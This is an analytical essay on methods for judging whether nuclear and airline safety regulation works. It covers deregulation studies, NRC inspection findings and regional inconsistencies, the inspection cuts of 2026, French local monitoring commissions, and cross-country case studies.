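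None of these is a safety rule. The NRC regulated the sold and unsold reactors alike, so comparing them removes its influence along with every other nationwide factor. The NRC still matters in Hausman's explanation, since its power to close an unsafe plant is one reason owners fear losing revenue. She warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety regulation or at a plant about to close permanently. Her data can't test the first warning, because no American reactor operated under a weaker regulator.

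EDF runs every French power reactor, so a comparison within France has to use differences between sites. Romain Bizet (2017) notes in a talk on deterrence and self-reporting that French plant managers declare their own safety events to the authorities. A site that declares more events may therefore be more dangerous or just have more candid managers.

### Airline deregulation

Airlines went through a similar change in 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes but the FAA continued to regulate safety. The Cato Institute's *Making Sense Airline Safety Debate*, which favours deregulation, reports an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before the change and 3.8 afterwards, a fall of 40 percent. But flying had been getting safer for decades, so accidents would probably have fallen without deregulation.

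The economist Nancy Rose dealt with this by projecting the earlier trend forward. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found weak evidence that accident rates after deregulation were lower than the trend predicted. With more data, Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, found no significant difference from a trend fitted to 1955–1977, though the rates for the last four years were slightly above it. Deregulation did not visibly harm safety by this test, but a projected trend is an uncertain estimate of what would have happened without deregulation, and a few more years of data can change the result.

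Research that Rose reviews also compared accidents by cause. If airlines were saving money on maintenance, accidents that began with equipment failure should have become more common relative to those with other causes, such as weather. Between 1970–1978 and 1979–1985, accidents per million departures fell by 54 percent at the established airlines, and those that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent. A separate study of 42 jet engines found that airlines left longer gaps between maintenance visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. These comparisons are more convincing than the overall trend because they test for the specific damage that critics had predicted.

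An evaluator also has to decide whose safety to count. Cheaper flights led some travellers to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous. By one estimate, this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose considers the shift from road to air assumed in that estimate implausibly large, but notes that even a fifth of it would have saved more than 300 lives a year, which exceeds the number of passengers killed on American airlines in any of the previous ten years.

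In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) also studied whether airlines become less safe when they are short of money, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Each airline averaged 1.35 accidents a year but only 0.165 fatal ones, so she based her main estimates on all accidents. A 7.6-percentage-point increase in an airline's profit margin was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents the following year, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own average, so good managers who achieve both profits and safety can't be the whole explanation. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and was absent among the largest.

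Rose repeated the analysis with incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and were almost 30 times as common. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, reports rose with profits, which may only mean that prosperous airlines report more. The data show other signs of uneven reporting. International flights had 1 to 5 percent of the incidents expected on comparable domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA was less likely to notice if an airline failed to report an incident that happened abroad.

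A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University complicates the link between profit and safety. Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News, the university's news service, he found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. They were least safe when they were close to a financial target and a small saving could determine whether they met it. Both studies could help the FAA decide which airlines to inspect most closely, but they are less useful for judging the FAA because it supervised all of these airlines.

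Vicki Bier and colleagues compared deregulation in aviation, rail and British nuclear power for the NRC. The headline of edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* gives their general conclusion, but they thought it was too soon to tell how competition would affect the safety gains made in the United States since Three Mile Island. Such comparisons can identify dangers to watch for, such as pressure to run old plants longer and harder, but they can't be used to estimate deregulation's effect on the safety of American reactors, because the industries differ in much more than how governments deregulated them.

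### Tests of airline safety measures

Rose's review includes one before-and-after case of a change in safety rules. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened its requirements for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. It required better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for a flight. Deaths per million passengers fell by more than half between 1970–1978 and 1979–1985. Most of the fall was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the causes the rules addressed.

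Rose calls the apparent effect dramatic, but it shrinks when compared with the change at larger airlines, whose accident rate fell by 54 percent over the same years without the new commuter rules. The commuter figure measures deaths per passenger and the other measures accidents per departure, so subtracting one from the other would be crude. Even so, much of the improvement at commuter airlines may have had causes that the whole industry shared. Deregulation also brought larger commuter airlines onto routes that jets had abandoned, and those airlines had about half the death rate of commuter airlines in general.

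The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, set out in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years. It later claimed a fall of 83 percent. Its measures may well have saved many lives, but there was no comparison group, and the 83 percent includes whatever fall would have happened without them. Worldwide, the risk had already been roughly halving every decade. The team also formed soon after 1996, when the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes killed 340 people, and a very bad year is usually followed by better ones.

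### From fewer outages to fewer disasters

A study can show that a rule reduced the proxy without showing how much it reduced the risk of disaster. Scrams reflect only some of the dangers that a probabilistic risk assessment counts. Suppose equipment faults and operator errors during normal running account for 40 percent of a plant's risk, and earthquakes, floods and fires account for the rest. Halving the faults and errors would cut the total risk by 20 percent. At Fukushima, a reform aimed at scrams could have halved faults and errors without raising the seawall to protect the plant from the tsunami.

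The benefit could also be larger than the proxy suggests. Operators whose training helps them avoid a shutdown may also respond better when one happens, which would make shutdowns less dangerous as well as rarer.

It could also be smaller, if utilities reduced outages by keeping reactors running when something was wrong. David and colleagues consider this implausible for the United States, because reactors there shut down automatically at set limits and the NRC watched those limits closely. Their argument is convincing for sudden faults but applies less to slow damage that never reaches a limit, like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which workers found during a refuelling outage.

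Aviation has enough accidents for a rough check on whether a proxy, such as the total accident rate, rises and falls with the fatal accident rate, and the results are mixed. In Rose's study of profits, fatal accidents followed the same pattern as accidents in general. But most studies of airlines that entered the market after 1978 found that their total accident rate was no worse than that of established airlines, while one put their fatal accident rate at 0.90 per million departures, against 0.22 for established airlines. An evaluator who relied on total accidents would have missed this gap, though it may be partly chance, because a few airlines with very few flights produced most of it.

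Reactors offer only one comparable check. The older of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, which did not melt down, was among the 47 plants in David and colleagues' study. It had the same cooling-system valve flaw that played a major part in the accident at the other reactor. Yet in the years up to 1979, its risk of an unplanned outage was the lowest in the sample, at a quarter of the average.

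## Inspection findings and operators' own reports

Violations and minor incidents are far more numerous than accidents, but they enter the record only if an inspector notices them or the operator reports them. The inspectors and operators who produce these figures are part of the regime being evaluated. An unplanned outage, by contrast, is hard to hide because the reactor stops producing electricity.

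The number on record is roughly a product of what happened and what people wrote down:

recorded violations = actual violations × share that someone notices and records

Suppose a plant cuts its violations from 20 a year to 15 while its inspectors become more thorough and record 60 percent of them instead of 40 percent. Recorded violations rise from 8 to 9 even though the plant has improved, which is a reporting effect. Similarly, a regulator that inspects less will record fewer violations even if nothing at the plants has changed.

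### Estimating what inspectors miss

NRC inspectors found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model violations and their detection together, to account for violations that inspectors missed.

In a simple version of his model, a plant commits violations at an average rate of λ per inspection period, and the inspector notices each one with probability p. If the violations follow a Poisson distribution, so do the recorded ones, with an average of λ × p. Three recorded violations could mean that the plant committed ten and the inspector noticed 30 percent of them, or that it committed four and the inspector noticed 75 percent.

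An analyst can begin to separate λ from p if the same inspectors visit several plants. These average counts are invented:

| | Inspector A | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Plant 2 | 4 | 2 |

Inspector A records twice as many violations as B at both plants, so A probably notices twice as large a share. Both inspectors record twice as many at plant 1 as at plant 2, so plant 1 probably has twice as many violations. But the table is equally consistent with A noticing all of 8 violations at plant 1 or 20 percent of 40. Counts like these can be used to rank plants and inspectors, but estimating how many violations go undetected requires a further assumption.

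Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, so that a violation one inspector missed and another later found would not be mistaken for a new one. He used the models to rank plants by their tendency to violate the rules, to study how detection rates varied among inspectors, and to examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences.

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, object that the method depends on strong assumptions about how unobserved factors are distributed, and that economic theory gives no reason to choose those assumptions. This objection is serious for any estimate of the total number of hidden violations, but it matters less for comparing inspectors who have seen the same plants.

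### How the NRC grades reactors

The NRC's present system, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000. Its predecessor had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The present process divides safety and security into seven areas, called cornerstones, which include emergency preparedness and the barriers that contain radiation. Every quarter, operators report on a set of performance indicators, including unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Inspectors separately look for failures to meet requirements.

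An inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who finds a failure first decides whether it is minor. The NRC generally does not document minor failures, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021). The NRC gives every other finding a colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. A green finding may need no further analysis, but the NRC assesses white, yellow and red findings in detail, sometimes after a discussion with the operator.

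Uselding (2015), writing on the NRC's blog, describes a white finding for poor maintenance that led to a failed fan belt on an emergency diesel generator, and a yellow finding for seals that would not have protected a room of electrical equipment from flooding. By late October 2015, the NRC had issued 428 green, 13 white and two yellow findings for the year. It issued no yellow or red findings from 2017 to 2020.

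The colours of a reactor's findings and indicators together determine how closely the NRC supervises it. The table simplifies the criteria in GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) and adds the ratings for 2025 that Nuclear Engineering International reported.

| Category | Findings and indicators | NRC response | Reactors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Baseline inspections | 90 |
| 2 | One or two white | Follow-up inspection of the problem and its correction | 5 |
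| 3 | Three white, or one yellow | Operator assesses itself; NRC inspects the causes | 0 |
| 4 | Several yellow, or one red | Improvement plan and NRC team inspection | 0 |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Shutdown; NRC may suspend or revoke the licence | 0 |

With 90 of 95 reactors in the top category, the ratings hardly distinguish one reactor from another. A reactor can have any number of green findings and stay in that category. The ratings are not much better at showing change, because chance could easily explain a rise from five to ten reactors below the top category. The NRC uses the categories to decide which plants need extra inspection, and they may serve that purpose well, but evaluating the whole regime requires a measure that varies among the plants in the top category.

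The colour also reflects how much a failure mattered at that plant, not how careless it was. The NRC attributes much of the fall in white, yellow and red findings since 2015 to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. A neglected fan belt might be a white finding at a plant with little backup power, but a green one after the operator installs another generator, which would make the plant safer without improving its maintenance.

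Errors in the NRC's database also carry over into research that uses its findings. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined 142 violations that the agency had handled outside the colour system, as it does for matters such as wilful misconduct. Staff had entered 50 of them incorrectly, including 13 that did not belong in that group.

### Differences between regions

Green findings are numerous enough for comparisons, but the number at a plant depends partly on which NRC office supervises it. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the NRC's four regions. Lesser violations, which pose very low risk, made up 98 percent of the total. CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results* gives the figures for 2000 to 2012.

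| Region | Reactors | Lesser violations | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 |
| Midwest | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 |
| Northeast | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 |
| Southeast | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 |

The rate in the West was 2.7 times the rate in the Southeast, while serious violations differed much less between regions. There were only about 220 serious violations in the 13 years, or two per reactor, so a modest regional difference could have gone unnoticed, but a gap as wide as the one in the table would almost certainly have been visible.

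GAO thought that inspectors in different regions were probably interpreting the rules differently. NRC staff had suggested that the reactors' ages or the hours spent on inspection might explain the gap, but the data supported neither. The region with the fewest inspection hours had the most lesser findings. Ownership is a better alternative explanation. Companies with several plants were most common in the Southeast and may have more resources for maintenance. NRC staff had suggested this too, and GAO accepted that they might be right.

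Regional totals can't show whether a region has strict inspectors or bad plants. If inspectors work mostly within one region, there is little of the overlap that the invented table relied on to separate the two.

In its formal reply, the NRC (2013) accepted that the regions differed on minor findings but maintained that its process was reliable and effective at assessing plants. It then ran tabletop exercises in which staff from headquarters and all four regions used the agency's guidance to identify and classify low-significance problems. The exercises were a good test because they compared the regions' judgement independently of the condition of their plants.

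Exercises confirmed that the NRC's regions applied some of the guidance differently, according to the agency's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015). Staff found no connection between these differences and inspectors' experience, but the regions had not always shared their training. The agency's annual self-assessments had missed the inconsistency because they focused on significant findings.

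The NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015. The gap between regions, which had peaked in 2013, then narrowed, and the number of green findings began to fall, partly because of the training. The narrowing is further evidence that inspectors had differed, since training them would not have made the plants more alike. But inspectors who agree are not necessarily right, and if the regions converged because the strict ones recorded fewer findings, some useful findings may have disappeared too.

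Lesser violations still contain some information about plants. Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Perry in Ohio were among the five sites with the most lesser violations per reactor and among the five with the most serious ones. Both were in the Midwest region, so how strict that region's office was could explain part of the overlap, but other plants under the same office did better.

Counts of serious violations can also reflect how closely inspectors look at a plant. Davis-Besse had the most, with 14, but some of these probably date from the closer examination that followed the discovery of its damaged reactor lid in 2002.

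### Fewer inspections from 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce baseline inspections. A 2024 law and a presidential order of May 2025 had directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. Staff calculated that the reductions, together with separate changes to security inspections, would cut direct inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, or by 38 percent.

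The commissioners changed some of the staff's proposals, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Staff had wanted to merge a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems into other work. The commissioners kept it but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They also made a new engineering inspection happen every three years instead of every year. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April they decided to phase out NRC-led security drills by 2028, after which operators will run the drills and the NRC will observe.

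The commissioners also raised the threshold for a green finding. A problem qualifies only if it had an actual effect, such as causing a shutdown or disabling safety equipment. A fault that had no such effect but might have caused trouble later is treated as minor. The operator must still correct it, but it will usually not appear in a public report. The NRC (2026) issued revised screening instructions on 30 April.

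Both changes will reduce the number of recorded findings even if the plants themselves do not change. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* acknowledges this for the new threshold. An evaluator comparing 2025 with 2027 could apply the new threshold to the older findings, but could not make a similar correction for faults that nobody looked for.

The staff argued for fewer inspections on the grounds that plants had improved since 2000. The yearly number of accident precursors had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Scrams since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings above green was about 70 percent lower from 2015 than before, though looser security thresholds account for some of that fall.

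Staff gave less weight to green findings because inspectors' interpretation of the threshold had changed. They also separated the green findings that inspectors discovered from self-revealing ones, which became apparent by affecting equipment or operation. The self-revealing findings fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years. Those that inspectors discovered fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose more than the self-revealing ones. The self-revealing findings are better evidence about the plants because they depend less on how hard inspectors look.

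These figures are good evidence that the plants improved, but they improved under about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so the figures don't show that 1,245 hours will be enough to maintain the improvement. The NRC accepts that it can't derive the necessary hours from the trends, and its staff listed slower detection of declining safety as a possible drawback. They also warned that giving inspectors more freedom to choose what to examine could make regions inconsistent again.

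NRC staff also considered how many findings each inspection procedure produced per hour. A procedure may produce few findings because the risk is low, or because operators prepare carefully for an inspection they know is coming. The flood-protection procedure produced few, so the NRC is moving its contents into inspections of severe-weather protection and equipment. Floods are rare but can disable several safety systems at once, so the number of findings is a poor guide to how valuable it is to look for weaknesses in flood protection.

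The NRC aims to assess the effect of the changes by December 2028, but this will be difficult because they apply to the whole fleet. If the agency had first reduced inspections at a random half of sites, it could have compared scrams and self-revealing findings between the two groups.

### Inspectors at distant plants

Inspectors may affect how plants behave as well as what gets recorded. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, studied inspections and emergency training at all American nuclear plants. They found that plants farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and employees who were less well trained for emergencies. This is surprising because resident inspectors work at every plant. They suggest that the NRC assigns less experienced inspectors to the distant plants, and that emergency training suffers as a result.

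In the later version, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises a plant's emergency training score by 0.3 percentage points. They equate this with about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry, or roughly $13 million per reactor, which is a lot for such a small change in the score. The dollar figure is less certain than the effect on training because it also depends on a link between training and lost revenue.

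A plant's distance from the regional office is by itself a weak basis for a causal claim, because it hardly ever changes and remote plants may differ in other ways, such as how easily they recruit skilled staff. Inspector assignments are more useful, because the same plant can have a veteran in some years and a novice in others. But the comparison is fair only if the NRC does not choose inspectors according to the plant's condition. If it sent veterans to troubled plants, experience would look less valuable than it is.

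Differences in reporting probably do not explain why distant plants have more recorded incidents. If the less experienced inspectors at those plants miss more problems, the records understate the true gap between distant and nearby plants. The records could overstate the gap, however, if novices record trivial problems that a veteran would dismiss.

The NRC's tabletop study found no link between inspectors' experience and the differences between regions. This is compatible with Amore and colleagues' result, because they studied how well plants prepare their employees, while the NRC studied how its staff classify minor problems.

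### Safety and candour in France

When something goes wrong at a French nuclear plant, its managers decide quickly, and largely on their own, whether the regulator's criteria for safety significance require them to declare it. Government inspectors check these decisions by reading the plant's paperwork on events the managers considered too minor to declare.

Bizet and colleagues examined whether local scrutiny changes what managers do. Since 2006, French law has required a local commission for every nuclear plant, with members from local government, environmental groups, plant unions and the community. The commissions cannot impose penalties, but they question managers at regular meetings and inform the public, and the better-funded ones hire independent experts. Their annual budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000.

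Managers have reason to worry about bad publicity. In 2014 Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant after it became public that managers had understated the seriousness of an incident.

Plants tended to declare more events after their commission was set up. On a naive reading, the commissions had made the plants more dangerous. To allow for candour, Bizet and colleagues treat the number of declared events as a product:

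declared events = E × ρ × z

The number of declared events is the product of the number that happen (E), the share that managers notice (ρ), and the share of those that they declare (z). Scrutiny that discourages concealment should reduce E and raise z, so the count could rise or fall. Suppose a reactor has 20 events a year, and its managers notice 80 percent and declare 80 percent of those. They declare 12.8 events, close to the real average of 12.9. If scrutiny cuts the events to 18 and raises the declared share to 90 percent, they declare 13.0, so the count barely changes even though the plant is safer and its managers are more honest.

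To distinguish changes in safety from changes in candour, Bizet and colleagues looked at events that managers cannot conceal. An automatic shutdown changes the plant's electrical output, and the regulator can easily detect an unplanned use of emergency safety systems, so changes in the number of these events can't come from candour. They also measured the electricity each reactor lost through unplanned stops and overrunning maintenance, as a sign of how carefully managers ran it. If these measures stay level while declarations of all events rise, managers are probably declaring a larger share of events.

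Bizet and colleagues also had to deal with reverse causation, because a commission may receive more money when people already worry about its plant. Each commission gets money from its local *département*, the French equivalent of a county, and the nuclear regulator matches that amount. An unexpected surplus or shortfall in the *département*'s revenue can therefore change the commission's budget for reasons unrelated to the reactor. The researchers used the difference between forecast and actual revenue to isolate these changes, then estimated how declarations responded to them.

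This is a clever source of variation, but it may not be entirely independent of the plant. A nuclear plant can be a large local taxpayer, so a problem there might affect both the *département*'s revenue and the number of events.

The October 2017 draft covers 234 reactor-years between 2008 and 2015. An extra €2,000 in a commission's annual budget, about 4 percent of the average, increased managers' compliance with the declaration rules by an estimated 1 percent. The draft reports no significant increase in safety care.

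That null result is weak evidence on its own, because the sample contained only about 240 events that managers could not conceal. A simple comparison between two halves of a sample that size would often fail to detect a fall of less than about 30 percent, and relying on budget surprises makes the estimate even less precise.

The title of a June 2017 talk on this work, *Fostering Nuclear Safety Through Local Monitoring* (Bizet, 2017), implied that local monitoring made plants safer, but the October draft found that it made operators more candid without making them significantly more careful. In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque (2020) used a longer record of deviations, which went back to 1978 and included breaches of radiation and environmental standards. They concluded that local monitoring significantly improves compliance with reporting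 duties but has "little or no direct effect on safety". A journal published the study under the same title in 2022.

Fuller declarations could still make reactors safer indirectly over time. One purpose of the French reporting system is to find design weaknesses that several reactors share. Correcting those weaknesses would benefit plants with rich and poor commissions alike, so a comparison between the two groups would miss the benefit.

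## Comparing national regimes through case studies

Studies of outages, violations and declared events mostly compare plants under one regulator, so they can't show whether another country regulates better. Some scholars have approached that question through case studies of a few countries, using archives, laws and interviews instead of large datasets to examine how each one regulates.

### Why France and the United States

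Case studies most often compare France and the United States because the two countries started with nearly the same reactor. Around 1970, France gave up its own gas-cooled design and began to build pressurised water reactors under licence from the American company Westinghouse. Libmann (2000) writes in *Safety by design* that EDF and the French government wanted to benefit from American experience.

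The two countries then regulated these reactors very differently. In France, the regulator, its technical experts and EDF's engineers settled most questions by debate. Participants call this the technical dialogue, and foreign observers have called it "French cooking". In the United States, the NRC wrote detailed requirements for many companies, and the companies could challenge those requirements in court. The table follows Lévêque's *La sûreté nucléaire* (2013), an economic analysis of American, French and Japanese regulation.

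| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | More than 25 | One, EDF |
| Reactors | Varied designs | A few standard series |
| Aim | Numerical goals for how safe is safe enough | Continuous improvement, with no numerical goal |
| Technical rules | Numerous and detailed | Fewer than 35 guides and rules since 1980 |
| Costs | Cost-benefit analysis for many new requirements | No formal cost-benefit analysis |
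| Courts and legislature | Close control of the regulator | Little involvement |
| Resident inspectors | At least two per plant | None |

### What two countries can show

The reasoning behind such comparisons goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases differ in only one respect and their results also differ, that respect probably explains the difference in results.

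France and the United States differ in at least seven respects. Separating the effects of k differences takes at least k + 1 countries, so seven differences would need at least eight, even if each difference simply adds its own effect and the analyst can measure safety perfectly. Eight countries might not be enough, because some of the differences tend to occur together. For example, a single operator makes a standard fleet more likely.

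There is also no established difference in results to explain, because the core-melt records of the two countries fit overlapping ranges of accident rates.

A case study can still provide good evidence about events within one country. If letters show that a regulator proposed a limit and backed down after the operator objected, they are direct evidence of the operator's influence, though not that the reactors became less safe.

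### The French "small world"

Mangeon and Pallez (2018), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, traced decisions of this kind in France from 1960 to 1985. They used about 300 documents, including minutes, inspection reports and technical assessments. Most came from the archives of IRSN, EDF, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the reactor builder Framatome. They also interviewed a few people who were in charge of nuclear safety at the time.

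Researchers wanted to explain why France, known for codifying everything, had so few rules for reactors. By the mid-1980s it had about 30 basic safety rules, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already published nearly a hundred guides by the end of the 1970s.

Part of their explanation is that nuclear safety was a "small world", in which people knew each other well enough to reach agreement without binding rules. The regulator, the expert institute and EDF all came under the Ministry of Industry. Engineers at all three had attended the same schools and moved between the organisations. The regulator's first offices were on the site of the atomic energy commission, which employed the experts.

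The rest of the explanation is political and commercial. After the 1973 oil shock, the government wanted reactors built quickly, without delays from regulation. Opponents were challenging building permits in court, and Mangeon and Pallez think officials probably kept technical rules non-binding partly to avoid more hearings and disputes.

Exports gave the French nuclear industry a reason to write more rules. When the South African utility Eskom invited bids for two reactors in 1974, it criticised the French offer for resting on weak national regulations. The French won anyway, but EDF and Framatome then wrote a set of design and construction rules to help them win other foreign orders. More written rules therefore don't necessarily mean a stricter regulator.

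The archives are most revealing about a numerical target that France briefly adopted. In July 1977, the minister of industry wrote to EDF that the chance of a reactor causing unacceptable consequences should not exceed one in a million a year. Lévêque gives the rough calculation behind the figure. France planned 50 reactors that would each run for 40 years, or 2,000 reactor-years in total. Officials thought that the expected number of serious accidents over that time should be between one in a hundred and one in a thousand:

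0.01 ÷ 2,000 = 5 in a million per reactor-year

0.001 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5 in a million per reactor-year

They chose a round number in between. EDF replied in October that using such targets was not well founded and in any case premature. In March 1978, the minister answered that the figures were only orders of magnitude.

This exchange is strong evidence that EDF could get a target softened. It is much less clear whether a firm target would have made the reactors safer, because nobody could have observed whether a reactor met it.

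Mangeon and Pallez describe and explain the French regime but explicitly do not judge it. A country with one operator, a close circle of experts and many binding rules would count against the "small world" half of their explanation. South Korea, which also has a single nuclear operator, would be a useful test.

Later events in France fit their account. A 2006 law made the regulator independent and gave it binding powers, which it used more after the Fukushima accident. In autumn 2016, 21 of France's 58 reactors stopped for checks on suspected defects. By then the small nuclear community had become more open, and the rapid construction of reactors had ended. Because both changed, the French case alone can't show which change mattered more.

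### Many rules or few?

Whether France has few nuclear rules depends on what the researcher counts. Bredimas and Nuttall, in *A Comparison of International Regulatory Organizations and Licensing Procedures*, place France among the countries with the most nuclear legislation. They count fewer than 10 acts of parliament but more than 50 decrees, ordinances and resolutions. Mangeon and Pallez count technical safety rules, of which there were far fewer.

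Whether a country's regime seems prescriptive also depends on which country it is compared with. A presentation published by the Nuclear Industry Association (2026), a British trade body, compares France with Britain, where operators have more freedom to choose how they demonstrate safety. In this comparison France is the more prescriptive country, though the slides describe the contrast as "nuanced". French rules have also become more binding since the 1980s, which explains part of the change in how France is described. To test whether "prescriptive" regimes are safer, an evaluator would need to define the term and apply that definition to every country and period.

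### Lévêque's four criteria

Lévêque goes further than Mangeon and Pallez and evaluates the regimes. He argues that a reactor's safety depends on too many things to reduce to one number, and that even a target such as a core damage frequency can't be observed directly. So he judges the regulator by whether it is independent, competent, transparent and strong.

Each criterion has an economic rationale. An operator knows more about its plant than the regulator does and has reasons to hide problems, so the regulator needs expertise, the power to inspect and penalties that deter. Independence protects the regulator from ministers who want cheap electricity or reactor exports, and from capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Transparency lets outsiders notice when capture happens.

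Japan failed on all four. Its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and senior ministry officials regularly took jobs at electricity companies. Most regulatory deliberations took place in private. Japanese plants had to withstand a loss of power for only 30 minutes, compared with eight hours in the United States and most other countries. The English version of the analysis, *Safety regulation* (2014), concludes that the 2011 disaster would probably have done less damage if the regulator and the companies had been more clearly separated.

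This causal claim is plausible, and official inquiries supplied much of the evidence for it. But the difference in blackout rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fukushima's 11-day outage would also have exceeded an eight-hour standard.

Lévêque also describes a plant that did much better under the same regulator. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima and was hit by a wave of the same height, but its reactors shut down normally and were undamaged. Former colleagues credit Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president of its operator, who had insisted on a 14.8-metre seawall although no rule required it. The weak regulator therefore left the outcome to the operator, roughly as Lévêque's theory predicts.

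He considers the American and French regimes good models with opposite faults. The NRC controls costs well, but it is slow because each major rule can lead to years of litigation. France can act quickly, but the quality of its regulation depends heavily on who runs the regulator. André-Claude Lacoste had led it for almost 20 years, and the president chooses a new head every six years. Continuous improvement also has no defined end point, so the regulator alone decides how much safety is worth paying for.

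Economic theory suggests that regulatory capture is a greater danger when there is only one company to regulate. Lévêque replies that a higher risk does not prove that capture has occurred, and that the remedy is stronger safeguards. France decided against resident inspectors because it feared they would grow too close to EDF. The US NRC uses them and accepts that risk to get first-hand information. The two countries differ in too many other ways for their experience to show which choice was better.

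His favourable verdicts rest on weaker evidence than his criticism of Japan. He points to the two regulators' legal powers and expertise, and to the respect they enjoy among regulators elsewhere. Some of his own examples cast doubt on how strong the NRC really was:

- After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama nearly led to a core melt, the NRC adopted new fire rules in 1980. Thirty years later, almost 50 reactors still did not comply.
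- In the mid-1980s, managers at the company that owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut chose to cut spending on safety. The NRC did not force its three reactors to shut until 1996.

Lévêque treats the fire rules as evidence against detailed technical standards and Millstone as evidence of bad incentives for managers. Both readings are reasonable, but they leave it unclear what a regulator would have to do to be judged weak. In a fairer test, the four criteria would be defined in advance, and assessors would score many regulators without knowing their countries' accident records. If regulators with low scores later got serious faults corrected at least as often as those with high scores, the criteria would be poor guides to safety.

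### Licensing in seven countries

Bredimas and Nuttall compared how Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States approve new nuclear plants. They relied mainly on official documents, including the reports that governments submit under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and also interviewed regulators, companies and others informally. They wrote about four years before the Fukushima accident, so their paper happens to provide a check on how well formal comparisons identify a weak regime.

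The paper compares the regulator's independence, its consultation of outside bodies, the licensing process and the number of laws. From these it derives advice on best practice, such as having an independent specialist regulator, no more than about ten main laws, and licences that expire after perhaps ten years. It therefore evaluates the regimes as well as describing them, but it has no measure of safety. Its recommendations reflect international guidance, the authors' reasoning and what each interest group seemed to want.

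One feature they thought worth exploring was Japan's double-check system, in which a Nuclear Safety Commission attached to the prime minister reviewed the main regulator's decisions. On paper, the commission had full power to evaluate those decisions. Lévêque, writing after the accident, found that it could not investigate or sanction the regulator, or investigate the operators.

Bredimas and Nuttall noted that the Japanese regulator sat inside a ministry, and they recommended independence, so it would be unfair to say they had endorsed Japanese safety. They were interested in the double check partly because it might reassure the public. Still, the episode shows how hard it is to tell from an organisation chart whether a check works. They could have asked how often the commission had overturned a decision or made an operator change a plant. Few or no such cases would have been evidence against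 the double check even before the accident.

### How designers reason about safety

Regulatory style might also affect safety earlier, when engineers choose a reactor's basic design. Verma's 2019 MIT doctoral thesis, *Epistemologies of safety*, compares how French and American designers make these choices. According to a profile in MIT News, Verma's research drew on historical data, trade publications, and interviews with designers, operators and regulators.

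Verma found that reactor designers take two broad approaches to safety. Some start from their company's earlier reactors and try to lower the calculated risk. Others are more critical of earlier designs, describe the safety they want in qualitative terms and consider a wider range of options. By the designers' own accounts, the qualitative thinking led them to new ideas and eventually to safer designs.

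This description is valuable because it shows that a regulator's numerical goals may have little to do with how engineers make their most important early choices. The claim about safer designs is harder to assess. Designers are likely to remember the thinking behind their successes better than ideas that failed, and they have an interest in believing that their own reactors are an advance. Independent engineers could test the claim by assessing designs from both approaches without knowing which was which. If the qualitative designs had neither better safety features nor lower calculated risk, that would be evidence against the claim.

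### Borrowed rules

France borrowed much of its early regulation from the United States, although all these comparisons treat the two countries as separate cases. Mangeon and Pallez found that EDF and the safety authorities agreed to apply the NRC's rules to Fessenheim and Bugey, the first French plants with Westinghouse-type reactors. Fessenheim had an American reference plant, Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. When French experts reviewed the two plants' safety reports, they cited American regulations to support their opinions.

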